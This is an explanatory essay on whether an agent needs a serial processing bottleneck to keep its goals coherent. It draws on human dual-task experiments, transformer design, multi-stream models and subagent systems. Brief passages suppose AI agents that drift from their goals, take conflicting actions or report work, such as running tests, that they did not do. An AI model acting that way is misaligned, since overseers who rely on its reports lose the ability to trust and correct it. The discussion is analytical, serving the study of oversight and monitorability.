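# Does a unified agent need a serial attention bottleneck to keep its goals coherent?

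## What a serial bottleneck is, and what it means for goals to be coherent

A serial bottleneck is a stage of processing that handles one item at a time, so that everything else must wait. Almost everyone has to work out two sums one after the other, for example, though most people can walk and talk at the same time. Many psychologists think the human mind has a bottleneck between perceiving and moving, at the point where a person chooses a response, and they call it the central bottleneck. Some theorists hold that this bottleneck makes a person act as one agent. Others explain it as a limit of the hardware, a strategy, or a side effect of circuits that several tasks share. Whether an agent needs a bottleneck to keep its goals coherent is now a practical question, because companies build AI agents (language models that take actions, such as editing files or sending messages, over many steps)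 and often run many of them at once. If an agent does need one, agents without one are a problem for the people who oversee them.

The human limit is puzzling because the brain does so much in parallel. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) contrasts breathing, speaking and chewing gum, which people do together without effort, with solving calculus problems and making a shopping list. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Crossroads*, the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen, a co-author of that paper, likened the roughly 30 billion neurons of the prefrontal cortex to processor cores in a 2018 talk. He doubted that so many cores should be unable to do two two-digit sums at once.

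Some pairs of tasks also fall between easy and impossible. In *Influence of Motor and Cognitive Tasks on Time Estimation*, volunteers did sums while sitting and while walking. On easy sums they got 99.6% right both ways, though scores that close to perfect could hide a small drop. On hard sums they fell from 94.7% when sitting to 91.3% when walking. Walking seems to use a little of something that hard arithmetic needs.

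### Four properties that people run together

"Bottleneck" can refer to at least four things: processing one item at a time, having a small capacity, passing all of an agent's major choices through a single decision point, and broadcasting one result to every part of the system. A system can have any of these without the others.

The programming language Python has a global lock that is a pure case of one-at-a-time processing. A thread, here and below, is one line of reasoning or action that runs step by step and may run beside others. Osmani explains in *The Orchestration Tax is You* that a program can start any number of threads, but only the thread that holds the lock can execute Python code. The lock has no small store, doesn't choose what the program should do, and broadcasts nothing. Two threads can take turns under it and still keep undoing each other's work. Some psychologists use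 "thread" in nearly the same sense. *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (2018) summarises the theory of threaded cognition, in which a person's tasks run as parallel threads that compete for memory, skills, perception and movement. Each of those resources serves one thread at a time, so a mind built that way could have several small locks instead of one global lock.

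Small capacity alone is like a narrow water pipe that feeds two taps. Both taps run at once, each with less pressure. Some theories of the human limit work this way. Hirsch and Koch (2024), in *Advancing an account of hierarchical dual-task control*, contrast this capacity sharing, where people choose two responses at the same time but more slowly, with an all-or-none bottleneck, where choosing the second response has to wait until the first choice is complete. The paper also describes two accounts that need no built-in shortage of capacity. In one, called crosstalk, two processes interfere because they use the same internal representation at the same time, as when a person has to press the right-hand key while saying "left". In the other, people could choose both responses at once but choose them one at a time as a strategy, because that works better.

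A chess program has a single decision point but needs neither serial processing nor broadcast. It can search millions of positions on many processors at once, compare the scores of all its legal moves, and play one move, which it sends only to the board. A busy mailing list has only broadcast. Any number of members can post at once and every post goes to everyone, but nobody decides anything.

Small capacity and broadcast are the pair most often confused, because the global workspace, the centrepiece of a leading theory of consciousness, has both. It is a small shared store whose current content goes out to all the specialised parts of a system. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes them. On this view, human brains need a selective clearing-house to avoid overload, but a high-capacity AI system could make large amounts of information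 available to many subsystems without a special workspace. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) supports a similar conclusion with a thought experiment in which a person's working memory grows from seven items to ten thousand. Intuitively, the person stays conscious and, if anything, becomes conscious of vastly more. The thought experiment concerns consciousness and relies on intuition, but it also works for agency, since it is hard to see why the person with the enormous memory would stop being one agent.

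These properties are difficult to tell apart from the outside. Fitousi (2025), in *Capacity and architecture of emotional face-ensemble coding*, used a "capacity coefficient" to measure how people's speed changes as more faces appear on a screen. A score of 1 matches a system that processes all the faces in parallel, each as fast as it would alone. A lower score means capacity is limited, and a higher one means extra faces help. People who judged the average emotion of a group scored above 1, and people who searched for one particular emotional face scored below 1. The low score fits a serial search, but it also fits a parallel one in which the faces suppress each other. Fitousi cites the psychologist James Townsend's work to argue that capacity and architecture are generally independent, with some exceptions (a serial system that has to get through every item will have limited capacity).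 Musslick and Cohen, in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, also warn that a parallel model can mimic a serial one's response times.

In *Is Consciousness the Brain's Consistency Model?*, the computer scientist Nagarajan proposes a behavioural test that could apply to both brains and AI systems. The system does two hard, independent tasks, first separately and then together under the same time limit. R is the quality of its work on both together divided by the quality on each alone. A fully parallel system scores about 1, and a system with a serial bottleneck scores far lower. Comparison with a parallel system that has the same computing power rules out a simple shortage of computing power as the cause. Nagarajan concedes that a simple lock produces the same result as a global workspace. A low score is therefore good evidence that some part of the system is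 serial, but it doesn't show whether that part decides or broadcasts anything.

### Three kinds of goal coherence

Goal coherence is the degree to which an agent's actions, at one moment and over time, serve the same set of goals and do not undo one another. Agents can fail at this in different ways, so it helps to distinguish between kinds of coherence.

An agent is coherent at a given moment if its simultaneous actions do not conflict. An animal's body prevents many such conflicts. *Human Consciousness* points out that nobody can turn left and right simultaneously, despite the brain's parallel processing, and that a cat doesn't hunt and wash at the same time. An AI agent with two threads has no such physical constraint, so it can accept an offer in one email and decline it in another within the same second. Part of what looks like mental unity in people may just result from having one body,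 which is one reason to be careful about applying human evidence to AI.

Coherence over time means that an agent's actions serve a stable goal. The failure to watch for in AI agents is goal drift, a gradual departure, during a long run, from the goal that somebody gave the agent. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts goal drift among the weaknesses of current agents, along with distractions in the environment and errors that pile up over long interactions. A stable goal doesn't require stable behaviour, though. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives the example of a cracking twig that may mean an enemy is near: fear, overruled until then, can take over and change the whole strategy. Whether that counts as incoherence depends on whether staying alive was among the goals all along. (It usually is.)

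Coherence can also mean that an agent's words match its actions. An agent that reports having run the tests should have run them, and an agent that announces a plan should follow it or report the change. Overseers rely heavily on this match because they can often read an agent's account of its work but can't check every action. The match can fail even when the agent's actions are perfectly consistent with each other. A competent embezzler pursues one goal for years, never takes two steps that conflict, and lies about all of it. A mechanism that unified an agent's actions might therefore not make it any more honest.

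Decision theorists use consistency to mean something different. They apply it to preferences, so that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, for example, should also prefer tea to water. Theorems in that field show that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions of this sort chooses as if it were maximising one utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. An agent can meet these conditions and still be incoherent in all the ways above. The embezzler's preferences may be perfectly consistent. An agent whose preferences change between noon and midnight, but are consistent at both times, has drifted without breaking any rule about preferences at a single time. Two flatmates with identical preferences can both buy milk on the way home because neither told the other. An agent can also pursue its goals coherently without having a single utility function. *The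 Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that evolved agents, including humans, have no such function, yet many humans finish degrees and raise children.

### How a language-model agent runs

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token it makes one pass through its network (a "forward pass"), drawing on all the text so far, and picks the next token from the probabilities that come out. It adds that token to the text and goes again. The probability of a whole text y is the product of these steps:

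p(y) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the model has to write them in order.

Within each step, the work is massively parallel. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the core mechanism, self-attention, roughly as follows. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the other tokens' keys to score how relevant they are, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. Many "heads" do this in parallel, and each can pick up a different kind of relation. Older recurrent networks read one word at a time and had to compress everything they had read into a single memory state, a bottleneck that transformers removed.

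The word "attention" is misleading here. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines attention in general as the flexible control of limited computational resources. For example, a person who follows one conversation at a party mostly loses the others. In self-attention, the weights add up to one, so tokens compete in a sense, but every head computes its own weights at the same time and nothing has to wait. Lindsay argues that self-attention serves more to build a good encoding of the text than to select under scarcity, and that its closest human analogue is priming, in which reading "hospital" makes "doctor" quicker to recognise. A transformer also has lossless access to all the preceding text, which no human reader has, as Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Static and Linear*. They built several kinds of forgetting into the attention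 mechanism to test whether the models would predict human reading times better, but none brought a statistically significant improvement over an ordinary transformer.

The narrow point is the model's output. At each step, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens chooses one token, worth at most about 17 bits, and an agent built on a single run of that model acts only through those choices. Each token then becomes input to every later step, which loosely resembles a broadcast. Later steps also reuse the keys and values from earlier ones, so more than the token itself carries over, but the text so far determines all of it. A single-run agent therefore has loose counterparts of all four properties, with a working memory far larger than any person's.

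Real agents add tools and other models to this loop. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multi-Stream LLMs* that even an advanced coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code is still a chat model underneath. It exchanges messages with the user, its tools and itself. The messages to itself are its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out an answer. Each message has to end before the next can start, so the agent can't read while it writes or act while it thinks.

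Engineers can loosen this in two ways. One is to give a single model several streams, which are sequences of text that it reads or writes at the same time. Su and colleagues train models to do this with a format like a table, where each column is a stream and each forward pass fills in one row. Each token can depend on the earlier rows of every stream, but not on what other streams contain in the same row. In one of their examples, a user is still typing about mixing bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner when the model notes the danger of toxic gas in its thinking stream and starts telling the user to stop in its output stream. Another example is rock, paper, scissors, which a model that takes turns can't play fairly. The game is fair here because neither stream can see the other's current row, but this also means that two output streams could begin conflicting actions in the same row. Most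 actions take many tokens to write out, which should leave time to catch the conflict. Su and colleagues also argue that extra streams can improve monitorability, meaning how well an observer can tell from a system's reasoning and actions what it is doing and why.

The other way is to use subagents. A subagent is a separate run of a model, with its own context, that works on part of a larger task. An orchestrator is the model run that divides the task among subagents and combines their results. Subagents share much less than streams do, since each typically receives only the messages sent to it. The orchestrator is a single decision point only if the subagents have to check with it before making any major choice. If each of them can delete files or spend money without approval, the system has as many decision points as it has subagents.

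### Necessary, sufficient or merely useful

Someone who thinks bottlenecks matter for goals could be claiming one of three things. The first is that a serial bottleneck is necessary, so no agent can keep its goals coherent without one. One clear case of a coherent agent with no bottleneck would refute this. The second is that a bottleneck is sufficient. One agent that has a bottleneck and still contradicts itself or drifts would refute that. The third and most modest claim is that a bottleneck is useful because it makes coherence more likely or easier to achieve. Each claim has a version for every pairing of the four properties with the three kinds of coherence, and evidence for one version may not bear on the others.

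Arguments that a serial bottleneck is necessary often concern a single decision. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote a 2021 passage in which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues argue that "any animal or autonomous AI system" must integrate its evidence and converge on one decision. That may well be right, but the chess program also converges on one decision, after an enormous parallel search. The argument also applies to each act separately. A person must decide which way to turn, but it doesn't follow that the same part of the brain must decide what to say next.

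Nagarajan conjectures that safe behaviour in systems of many agents may require some form of workspace-like coordination. The conjecture rests on an analogy with multiprocessors, for which nobody can write correct programs without a consistency model, a set of rules about the order in which processors see each other's changes. But the analogy supports a weaker requirement than a bottleneck. Programmers also write correct software for machines with relaxed consistency models, which allow two processors to see some changes in different orders. The programmers need to know the rules, but the rules don't have to put all changes in a single order.

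One-at-a-time processing alone seems unlikely to be sufficient for coherent goals, since two threads can still interfere with each other under Python's lock. It is more plausible that a single decision point, or several of the properties together, would be sufficient. Usefulness is the hardest of the three to test because no single case can settle it. Testing it requires comparing agents that have the same model, task and computing budget and differ only in the bottleneck, but removing a bottleneck usually changes how much computing an agent does.

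## Experiments on people doing two tasks at once

Psychologists study the central bottleneck with trials that last a second or two. In a typical trial, a person hears a tone and says "high" or "low". Shortly after the tone, a letter appears on a screen, and the person presses the left key for an H or the right key for an S. The experimenter varies the gap between the tone and the letter and times each response from its own stimulus. When the gap is long, people respond to the letter about as fast as they would without the tone. As the gap shrinks, they respond to the tone at about the same speed but to the letter more slowly. This slowing is called the psychological refractory period.

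When two stimuli come in quick succession, people respond late to the second. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, credits the first demonstration of this delay to Telford, who in 1931 named it after the refractory period that follows a neuron's firing. The analogy is loose, because a neuron that has just fired ignores an ordinary stimulus instead of responding late. Experimenters have since found the delay with many pairings of hands, feet, voice and eyes. In tasks that involve a choice, surprise can't explain it, because people are nearly as slow when the gap between the stimuli is the same on every trial. A first stimulus that needs no response hardly slows the response to the second.

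### How a queue produces the delay

Suppose that each task needs 100 milliseconds (ms) to perceive the stimulus, 150 ms to choose a response and 100 ms to move, so a task done alone takes 350 ms. Suppose also that the person can make only one choice at a time, but perceiving and moving can overlap with any other step. The tone sounds at 0 ms and the letter appears at 50 ms. The person has perceived the tone by 100 ms, chosen a word by 250 ms and said it by 350 ms. They have perceived the letter by 150 ms, but they are still choosing the word, so the choice of key has to wait until 250 ms. They finish choosing the key at 400 ms and press it at 500 ms. That is 450 ms after the letter appeared, which is 100 ms longer than the task takes alone because of the wait.

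More generally, call the gap G, and let P, C and M be the times for perceiving, choosing and moving, with 1 for the tone task and 2 for the letter task. The response time to the letter is then

RT₂ = max(P₂, P₁ + C₁ − G) + C₂ + M₂

The "max" term is the time from the letter's appearance until the person can start choosing a key for it. They can start only after perceiving the letter and choosing a response to the tone. While the tone is causing the delay, each millisecond cut from the gap between the tone and the letter makes the response to the letter a millisecond slower.

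The same arithmetic can show which stage is the bottleneck. If the letter is faint, perceiving it might take 150 ms instead of 100. At a 50 ms gap, the person has then perceived it by 200 ms, but still has to wait until the choice of word ends at 250 ms. The key still goes down at 500 ms, because the extra 50 ms of perception falls within time the person would have spent waiting anyway. If the letter is clear but the rule linking letters to keys is confusing, choosing a key might take 200 ms instead of 150. That choice runs from 250 to 450 ms, and the key goes down at 550 ms, which is 500 ms after the letter appeared. The extra 50 ms of choosing delays the response by the full 50 ms, and it does so at every gap.

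| Gap (ms) | Normal letter task (ms) | Faint letter (ms) | Confusing rule (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 550 |
| 50 | 450 | 450 | 500 |
| 100 | 400 | 400 | 450 |
| 150 | 350 | 400 | 400 |
| 300 | 350 | 400 | 400 |

Pashler compares this to a bank with one teller. A customer who fills in a deposit slip slowly while the teller is serving someone else loses no time, but one who spends three extra minutes at the window always leaves three minutes later.

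Real experiments fit the table well. In an experiment by McCann and Johnston that Pashler describes, people pressed a key according to the size of a shape. When the experimenters shuffled which size went with which key, responses slowed by about 60 ms at both short and long gaps. Several experiments with dimmer stimuli found the other pattern, in which the slowdown shrinks at short gaps. Making the first movement also seems to delay the second response only a little. When Pashler and Christian required three keypresses instead of one as the first response, people took 489 ms longer to finish the sequence, but their spoken second response came only 64 ms later. If the only bottleneck were in choosing responses, the second response would not have been delayed at all. Pashler suggests that people sometimes have to correct a sequence partway through, which would occupy the bottleneck again.

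"Choosing a response" is shorthand for a wider set of operations, including recalling the partner of a memorised word and mentally rotating a letter to see whether it is a mirror image. These operations must be done one at a time, but recognising a familiar shape or finding a target in a cluttered display can overlap with them. The bottleneck therefore limits some of what people ordinarily call thinking, which makes it more relevant to agency than a limit on pressing keys would be.

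### A fixed limit, a strategy or a shared supply

Pashler, building on an idea Welford proposed in the 1950s, argues that the limit is structural, meaning that the brain can't carry out these operations for two tasks at once. The mechanism could be in one place, spread across the brain, or made up of two processes that block each other. On his account, practice might speed it up, but no instruction or reward should let two choices overlap.

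In *A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance* (1997), David Meyer and David Kieras explain queuing as a strategy. In their computer models, a person can follow two sets of if-then rules at once, and so can choose two responses at the same time. The firm limits are in perceiving and moving (the eyes can't look in two places, for example), and executive processes schedule the tasks around those limits and the priorities the person has been given. On this view, people queue the tasks in the standard experiment because they are told to answer the first stimulus first. People may also queue tasks because it helps them keep track of which response belongs to which stimulus, a possibility reviewed in *Efficient multitasking* (Fischer and Plessow, 2015).

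Navon and Miller, and then Tombu and Jolicœur, worked out the capacity-sharing explanation in the early 2000s. In their models, people can divide capacity between the tasks as they like, and giving all of it to one task first is just an extreme case.

Sharing is hard to tell from queuing. With the 50 ms gap, equal sharing would mean that from 150 ms onwards each choice gets half the supply and runs at half speed. The choice of word has 100 ms of work left at that point, so it would end at 350 ms. By then the choice of key would have done 100 ms of its 150 ms of work. It would finish the rest at full speed by 400 ms, as it did in the queue, so the response to the letter would still take 450 ms. A faint letter and a confusing rule would also have the same effects as before. Only the response to the tone would differ, taking 450 ms instead of 350 ms. If the choice of word got 90% of the supply,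 that response would take 361 ms, and an experimenter could easily miss the difference.

So the results that led Pashler to propose a fixed bottleneck fit the idea of a limited capacity shared between the tasks about as well. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have studied how practice and payment affect performance, and have examined responses to the first task as well as the second.

### What practice changes

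Fischer and Plessow describe some early demonstrations of parallel work. Pianists could sight-read difficult music while repeating speech, and two people trained for 17 weeks until they could read stories and take dictation at the same time almost as well as they could do each alone. Critics replied that tasks like these leave enough slack for people to switch quickly between them instead of doing both at once.

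Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001), in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, removed much of that slack by presenting two short tasks at the same instant. Eight students said "one", "two" or "three" to a low, medium or high tone, and pressed one of three keys to show where a letter O had appeared. The analysis left out one student, who made too many errors. Both tasks counted equally, the students could respond in either order, and fast correct responses earned bonuses. In the first session that combined the tasks, spoken responses took 725 ms, against 604 ms when the students did only that task. Three sessions later, after about 2,000 trials of each task, the times were 456 ms and 445 ms. Over the same period, the time that combining the tasks added to the keypress fell from 46 ms to 4 ms. Neither remaining difference was statistically significant.

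This result suggests parallel choice, but a bottleneck could also produce it. By the last session the whole keypress response took 283 ms, far less than the spoken response. If the students had finished choosing a key before they started choosing a word, a bottleneck would not have delayed either response. Defenders of the bottleneck theory call this a latent bottleneck.

Schumacher and colleagues anticipated the objection and ran two more experiments. In one, the same students did the same tasks under the standard procedure, with the tone first and an instruction to answer it first. Keypresses slowed again at short gaps between the tone and the O, and their error rate rose from 2.6% to 12%. They took this as evidence that the instruction causes one task to wait for the other. But a latent bottleneck also predicts a delay here, because showing the O later and having students respond to it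 second makes the choice of key overlap with the choice of word again.

Their other experiment is harder to dismiss. Eleven new students learned a scrambled pairing of positions and keys, which made the keypress about as slow as the spoken response, so the two choices were likely to overlap. By the sixth session, doing both tasks at once barely slowed some students but still slowed others a lot. On average, it added 96 ms to the spoken response and 56 ms to the keypress. The students who barely slowed down are the best evidence that people can choose two responses at once, but the averages show that a week or so of practice isn't enough for everyone. Schumacher and colleagues attribute the difference to temperament, with some people scheduling their tasks daringly and others cautiously.

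The newest reply is a 2025 study by Schubert, Liepelt and Strobach, which Leonhardt (2026) summarises in *Psychology: Study shows limits of multitasking*, a statement from the University of Halle-Wittenberg. In three experiments, people judged the size of a circle with a keypress and the pitch of a sound by voice, and practised for up to twelve days. They became very good at it, but even tiny changes to the tasks made them slower and less accurate. Schubert takes this as evidence that the practised brain still doesn't work fully in parallel and has only learned to arrange the steps so that they don't interfere with each other. Such a delicate arrangement would fail if one step changed length, but so might any finely tuned skill, including one for choosing two responses at once. The result therefore favours a latent bottleneck but doesn't settle the question.

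Dux, Marois and colleagues concluded from brain imaging in 2009 that training improves multitasking by speeding up processing in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Faster choices shorten the second task's wait, even if people still make them one at a time.

### Paying people to work in parallel

Yue, Newton and Marois (2025) argue in *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking* that queuing is not a strategy, because people still queue tasks even when handling them in parallel would be more efficient and pay better.

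In one experiment, twelve volunteers heard one of eight sounds, each with its own key to press, and saw a coloured disc, to which they had to say one of two made-up syllables. On some trials the sound and the disc came together. On others the sound came 300 ms earlier, but the volunteers still had to respond to the disc first. If they had to deal with the disc before starting on the sound, the time from sound to keypress should be 300 ms longer on these trials, but there should be no such delay if they could work on both tasks at once. The experimenters explained this to the volunteers with a diagram and told them that working in parallel was their only chance of a bonus when the sound came early. They paid 7.8 cents for each correct keypress that beat a deadline.

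The volunteers still did the tasks one at a time. Their keypresses were 208 ms later, and less accurate, when the sound came early. On a measure combining speed and accuracy, the delay was 380 ms, which was not significantly different from the predicted 300 ms. To check that people hadn't given up, the experimenters tested eight others with an easier deadline and found a delay of 288 ms. In a group of nine with more practice, the delay was only 137 ms. This group also rushed their response to the disc by 118 ms and made more mistakes on it. Rushing would have let them start on the sound sooner, which plausibly explains the shorter delay, but the experimenters arrived at this explanation after seeing the data.

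This is strong evidence against the idea that people queue only because an experimenter asked them to, or because they haven't noticed a better way. It is weaker evidence that nobody can ever avoid queuing. The experimenters chose awkward pairings, in which people responded to sounds with their fingers and to colours with speech, so that the choices would stay effortful. Schumacher and colleagues used more natural pairings in their first experiment and gave far more practice. Both results may well be right. Perhaps most people can't stop queuing at will on a new task, but some can avoid it on a familiar one.

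### Evidence from the first response

A fixed bottleneck should let the first task run at full speed, because nothing is ahead of it in the queue. Mittelstädt, Mackenzie and Miller (2022), in *Evidence of Resource Sharing in the Psychological Refractory Period (PRP) Paradigm*, tested this in four online experiments with about 40 people each. The second task began either 50 ms or one second after the first, and half the participants did the tasks in the opposite order, so that neither position had the easier task. With a one-second gap, the first task is usually over when the second begins, and a bottleneck model predicts that the second response will be no faster than the first.

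In all four experiments the second response was faster than the first, taking 510, 528, 515 and 517 ms compared with 620, 631, 698 and 697 ms. Mittelstädt and colleagues infer that people hold back some capacity, perhaps a tenth, during the first task to be ready for the second, and then devote their full capacity to the second.

Haste does not seem to explain the difference. People also made more errors on the second task, clearly in three of the four experiments, but the 53 participants who were more accurate on the second task were still much faster on it (507 ms against 739 ms).

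The size of the difference is a problem for the simple version of the theory. Even if all 510 ms of the second response in the first experiment were spent choosing, which is a generous assumption, working at 90% of full speed would add only about 57 ms, roughly half of the 110 ms that separated the two responses. Either people hold back much more than a tenth, or something else also slows the first response.

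The obvious alternative explanation is preparation, since people have to keep two sets of rules in mind during the first task and only one afterwards. Mittelstädt and colleagues tested this in their last experiment by adding blocks in which each trial had only an arrow or a tone. People still had to keep both sets of rules ready and, unlike in the two-task blocks, didn't know which task was coming. If only preparation mattered, the first response should have been quicker in the two-task blocks. Responses to tones were quicker, at 686 ms against 766 ms on trials where the task had just changed. But responses to arrows were slower, at 729 ms against 588 ms, as sharing predicts if the tone that follows draws capacity away from the arrow. The arrow result is hard to explain by preparation alone, but the evidence for sharing would be stronger if responses to tones had also been slower in the two-task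 blocks.

Other findings also suggest that the second task gets some processing early. Fischer and Plessow describe experiments in which a person's upcoming response to the second stimulus speeds or slows their response to the first, a form of crosstalk. Defenders of the bottleneck reply that the second stimulus can activate a response automatically, but the final selection of that response must still wait until the first response has been selected. This amendment makes their theory consistent with the crosstalk results but also harder to refute.

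Researchers still haven't agreed on what causes the delay when people do two tasks at once. *Visual-manual response selection produces dual-task interference in auditory-verbal memory encoding* (2026) lists an all-or-none bottleneck and capacity sharing as possible causes. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* (2025) lists structural and strategic bottlenecks.

### Watching the queue in the brain

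Ordinary brain scans are too slow to show which of two tasks the brain is working on at any moment. Yue and colleagues used a powerful scanner that took an image every 199 ms, about ten times faster than usual, and chose tasks hard enough to take about a second each. Their 26 volunteers moved their eyes to one of eight positions in response to a sound and pressed one of eight buttons in response to a colour. The second response took 1,607 ms when the second stimulus followed the first by 300 ms, and 1,072 ms when it followed by 1,500 ms. The first response was only 32 ms slower with the shorter gap.

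The team then trained a program on single-task trials to recognise which of the eight versions of a task a person was doing from the pattern of activity in a brain area. Applying it to trials with two tasks let them follow each task separately. In the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas active during many kinds of effortful task, the pattern for the first task appeared without delay. The pattern for the second peaked 697 ms later than when people performed that task alone. In the auditory cortex, a sound that came second produced its pattern without a comparable delay. People whose second pattern started later also tended to have longer response delays, although the correlation was moderate (0.44) and didn't hold for the time the pattern peaked.

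These are the most direct observations of the queue so far, with two qualifications. First, the evidence that perception runs in parallel comes from hearing alone, because eye movements during the sound task disturbed the signals from the visual cortex. Second, the motor areas peaked at the same time as the multiple-demand network, whereas they would have peaked later if moving simply followed choosing. Yue and colleagues conclude that motor areas take part in choosing. If so, the bottleneck consists of general and specialised areas working together rather than a single gate.

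Imaging can't show whether the queue is structural or strategic, because someone who chose to put off the second task would presumably have the same late pattern as someone who had no alternative. The claim that the queue isn't strategic therefore still rests on the experiments with money. Fischer and Plessow also mention an imaging study in which researchers nudged people towards more serial or more parallel work. Choosing responses mainly involved the lateral prefrontal cortex when people worked serially and the striatum when they worked more in parallel, which suggests the brain has more than one way of handling two tasks.

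### What decides who goes first

If tasks queue at a bottleneck, something must set their order, and whatever does so is at least as plausible a candidate for the agent's decision-maker as the bottleneck. Sigman and Dehaene (2006), in *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck*, studied how the order is set by letting people choose it. Participants judged whether a number was larger or smaller than 45 and whether a tone was high or low. The number and tone came in an unpredictable order, up to a second apart, and participants could answer either one first. They almost never answered both together. When the stimuli were simultaneous, the two responses fell within 150 ms of each other on only 0.8% of trials.

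Much of the ordering seemed to happen without deliberate choice. Writing the number as a word, which makes it slower to read, made people more likely to answer the tone first. With words, the tone could come about 38 ms later than with digits and still have an even chance of being answered first. Using a number close to 45, which made the comparison harder, had no detectable effect on the order, even though it slowed responses more than spelling out the number did. So the task that gets through perception sooner tends to enter the bottleneck first, regardless of its importance. People also had a noisy bias toward answering the number first.

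People can overrule this default. Otermans, Parton and Szameitat (2021), in *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking*, review experiments in which participants followed an instructed order even when it changed from trial to trial, and they test whether such coordination uses working memory. Thirty people memorised five to seven letters, did a few trials of either one task or two, and then tried to recall the letters. They recalled fewer after doing two tasks. Otermans and colleagues conclude that queuing needs active control, such as holding one task back and restarting it later, and that this control draws on working memory. Structural and strategic theories require much the same control processes, but in structural theories these processes deal with the consequences of the bottleneck, while in strategic theories they produce it.

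A bottleneck therefore doesn't automatically put the most important task first. A person who handled choices in order of arrival could attend to every trivial interruption and neglect what they set out to do. If coherent goals depend on any of these mechanisms, they are at least as likely to depend on the control that overrides the default order as on the bottleneck itself.

The experiments can't show what would happen to a person's goals without the queue, because the two tasks are unrelated. A response can be late or wrong, but it can't contradict the other one, just as saying "high" doesn't undo a keypress. Schumacher's practised students come closest to people without a queue. In their last session, they made errors on 5.4% of tones and 5.6% of keypresses when doing both tasks, compared with 3.1% and 4.7% when doing only one. They stayed reasonably accurate, but their tasks didn't allow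 two simultaneous choices to conflict. A test of coherence would need tasks in which the right choice for one depends on the choice made for the other, such as a task in which both hands spend from the same budget. The delay also can't be used to determine what the queue is for, since response times could be exactly the same whether the queue protects a person's goals or is an accidental limit of the brain's wiring.

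## Theories of what the human bottleneck is for

Besides queuing their choices, people act on very little of the information that reaches them. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, while the senses take in about a billion. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.)

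Their main example is typing. A very fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each keystroke would carry about 4.7 bits. But readers can often guess the next letter of an English text, and Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that each character carries only about one bit. The typist's rate is therefore

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

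Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Most people type at well under 10 bits per second. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51 words a minute, which is about 4 bits per second by the same calculation.

Slow fingers don't seem to explain the bottleneck. Tommy Cherry, who set a record for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds before he put the blindfold on. Identifying one arrangement of the cube takes about 65 bits, so he took in roughly 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18. Estimates for reading (28 to 45) and speech (39, though that figure ignores some of the redundancy in language) are higher, so the figure of about 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

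On the input side, one colour-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second. Each eye has about six million of these cells, which together can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, over 100 million times what the typist uses.

The estimate leaves out much of what the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the total would be "vastly higher" if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He and Andrew Pruszynski followed up with *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2025). But Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) reconciles the two positions by treating the 10 bits as a count of high-level choices only. Someone solving a Rubik's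 cube decides a few times a second which face to turn, while practised movements, the spinal cord, touch and the cube's mechanism determine the details of each turn.

A slow system is also not necessarily a serial one. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between sensory input and behavior would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. It would still be about 100,000 to one. Most of the gap exists because people discard information. For example, a driver needs to know that the light is red but can ignore nearly everything else in view. The rate also doesn't show how many things a person is doing, since two parallel tasks at 5 bits per second each add up to the same 10 bits per second as one task. The queueing of choices is what matters for goals, and the evidence for it comes from the reaction-time experiments.

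Researchers have proposed at least five explanations for the human bottleneck. They differ most clearly in their predictions about an agent with more than one body, such as one that drives fifty delivery vans at once.

### Something is in short supply

The oldest explanation is that deciding uses a scarce resource. In *Perception and Communication* (1958), Donald Broadbent described a filter in front of a channel of limited capacity. The filter lets through only sounds with a chosen physical feature, such as coming from the left, and the person recognises only those. Daniel Kahneman's *Attention and Effort* (1973) replaced the channel with a pool of mental effort that people can divide between tasks. The explanation fits the finding that people usually do worse at two tasks together than at either alone. It also fits the observation that people's pupils widen as they hold more digits in memory,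 as if they were using more effort.

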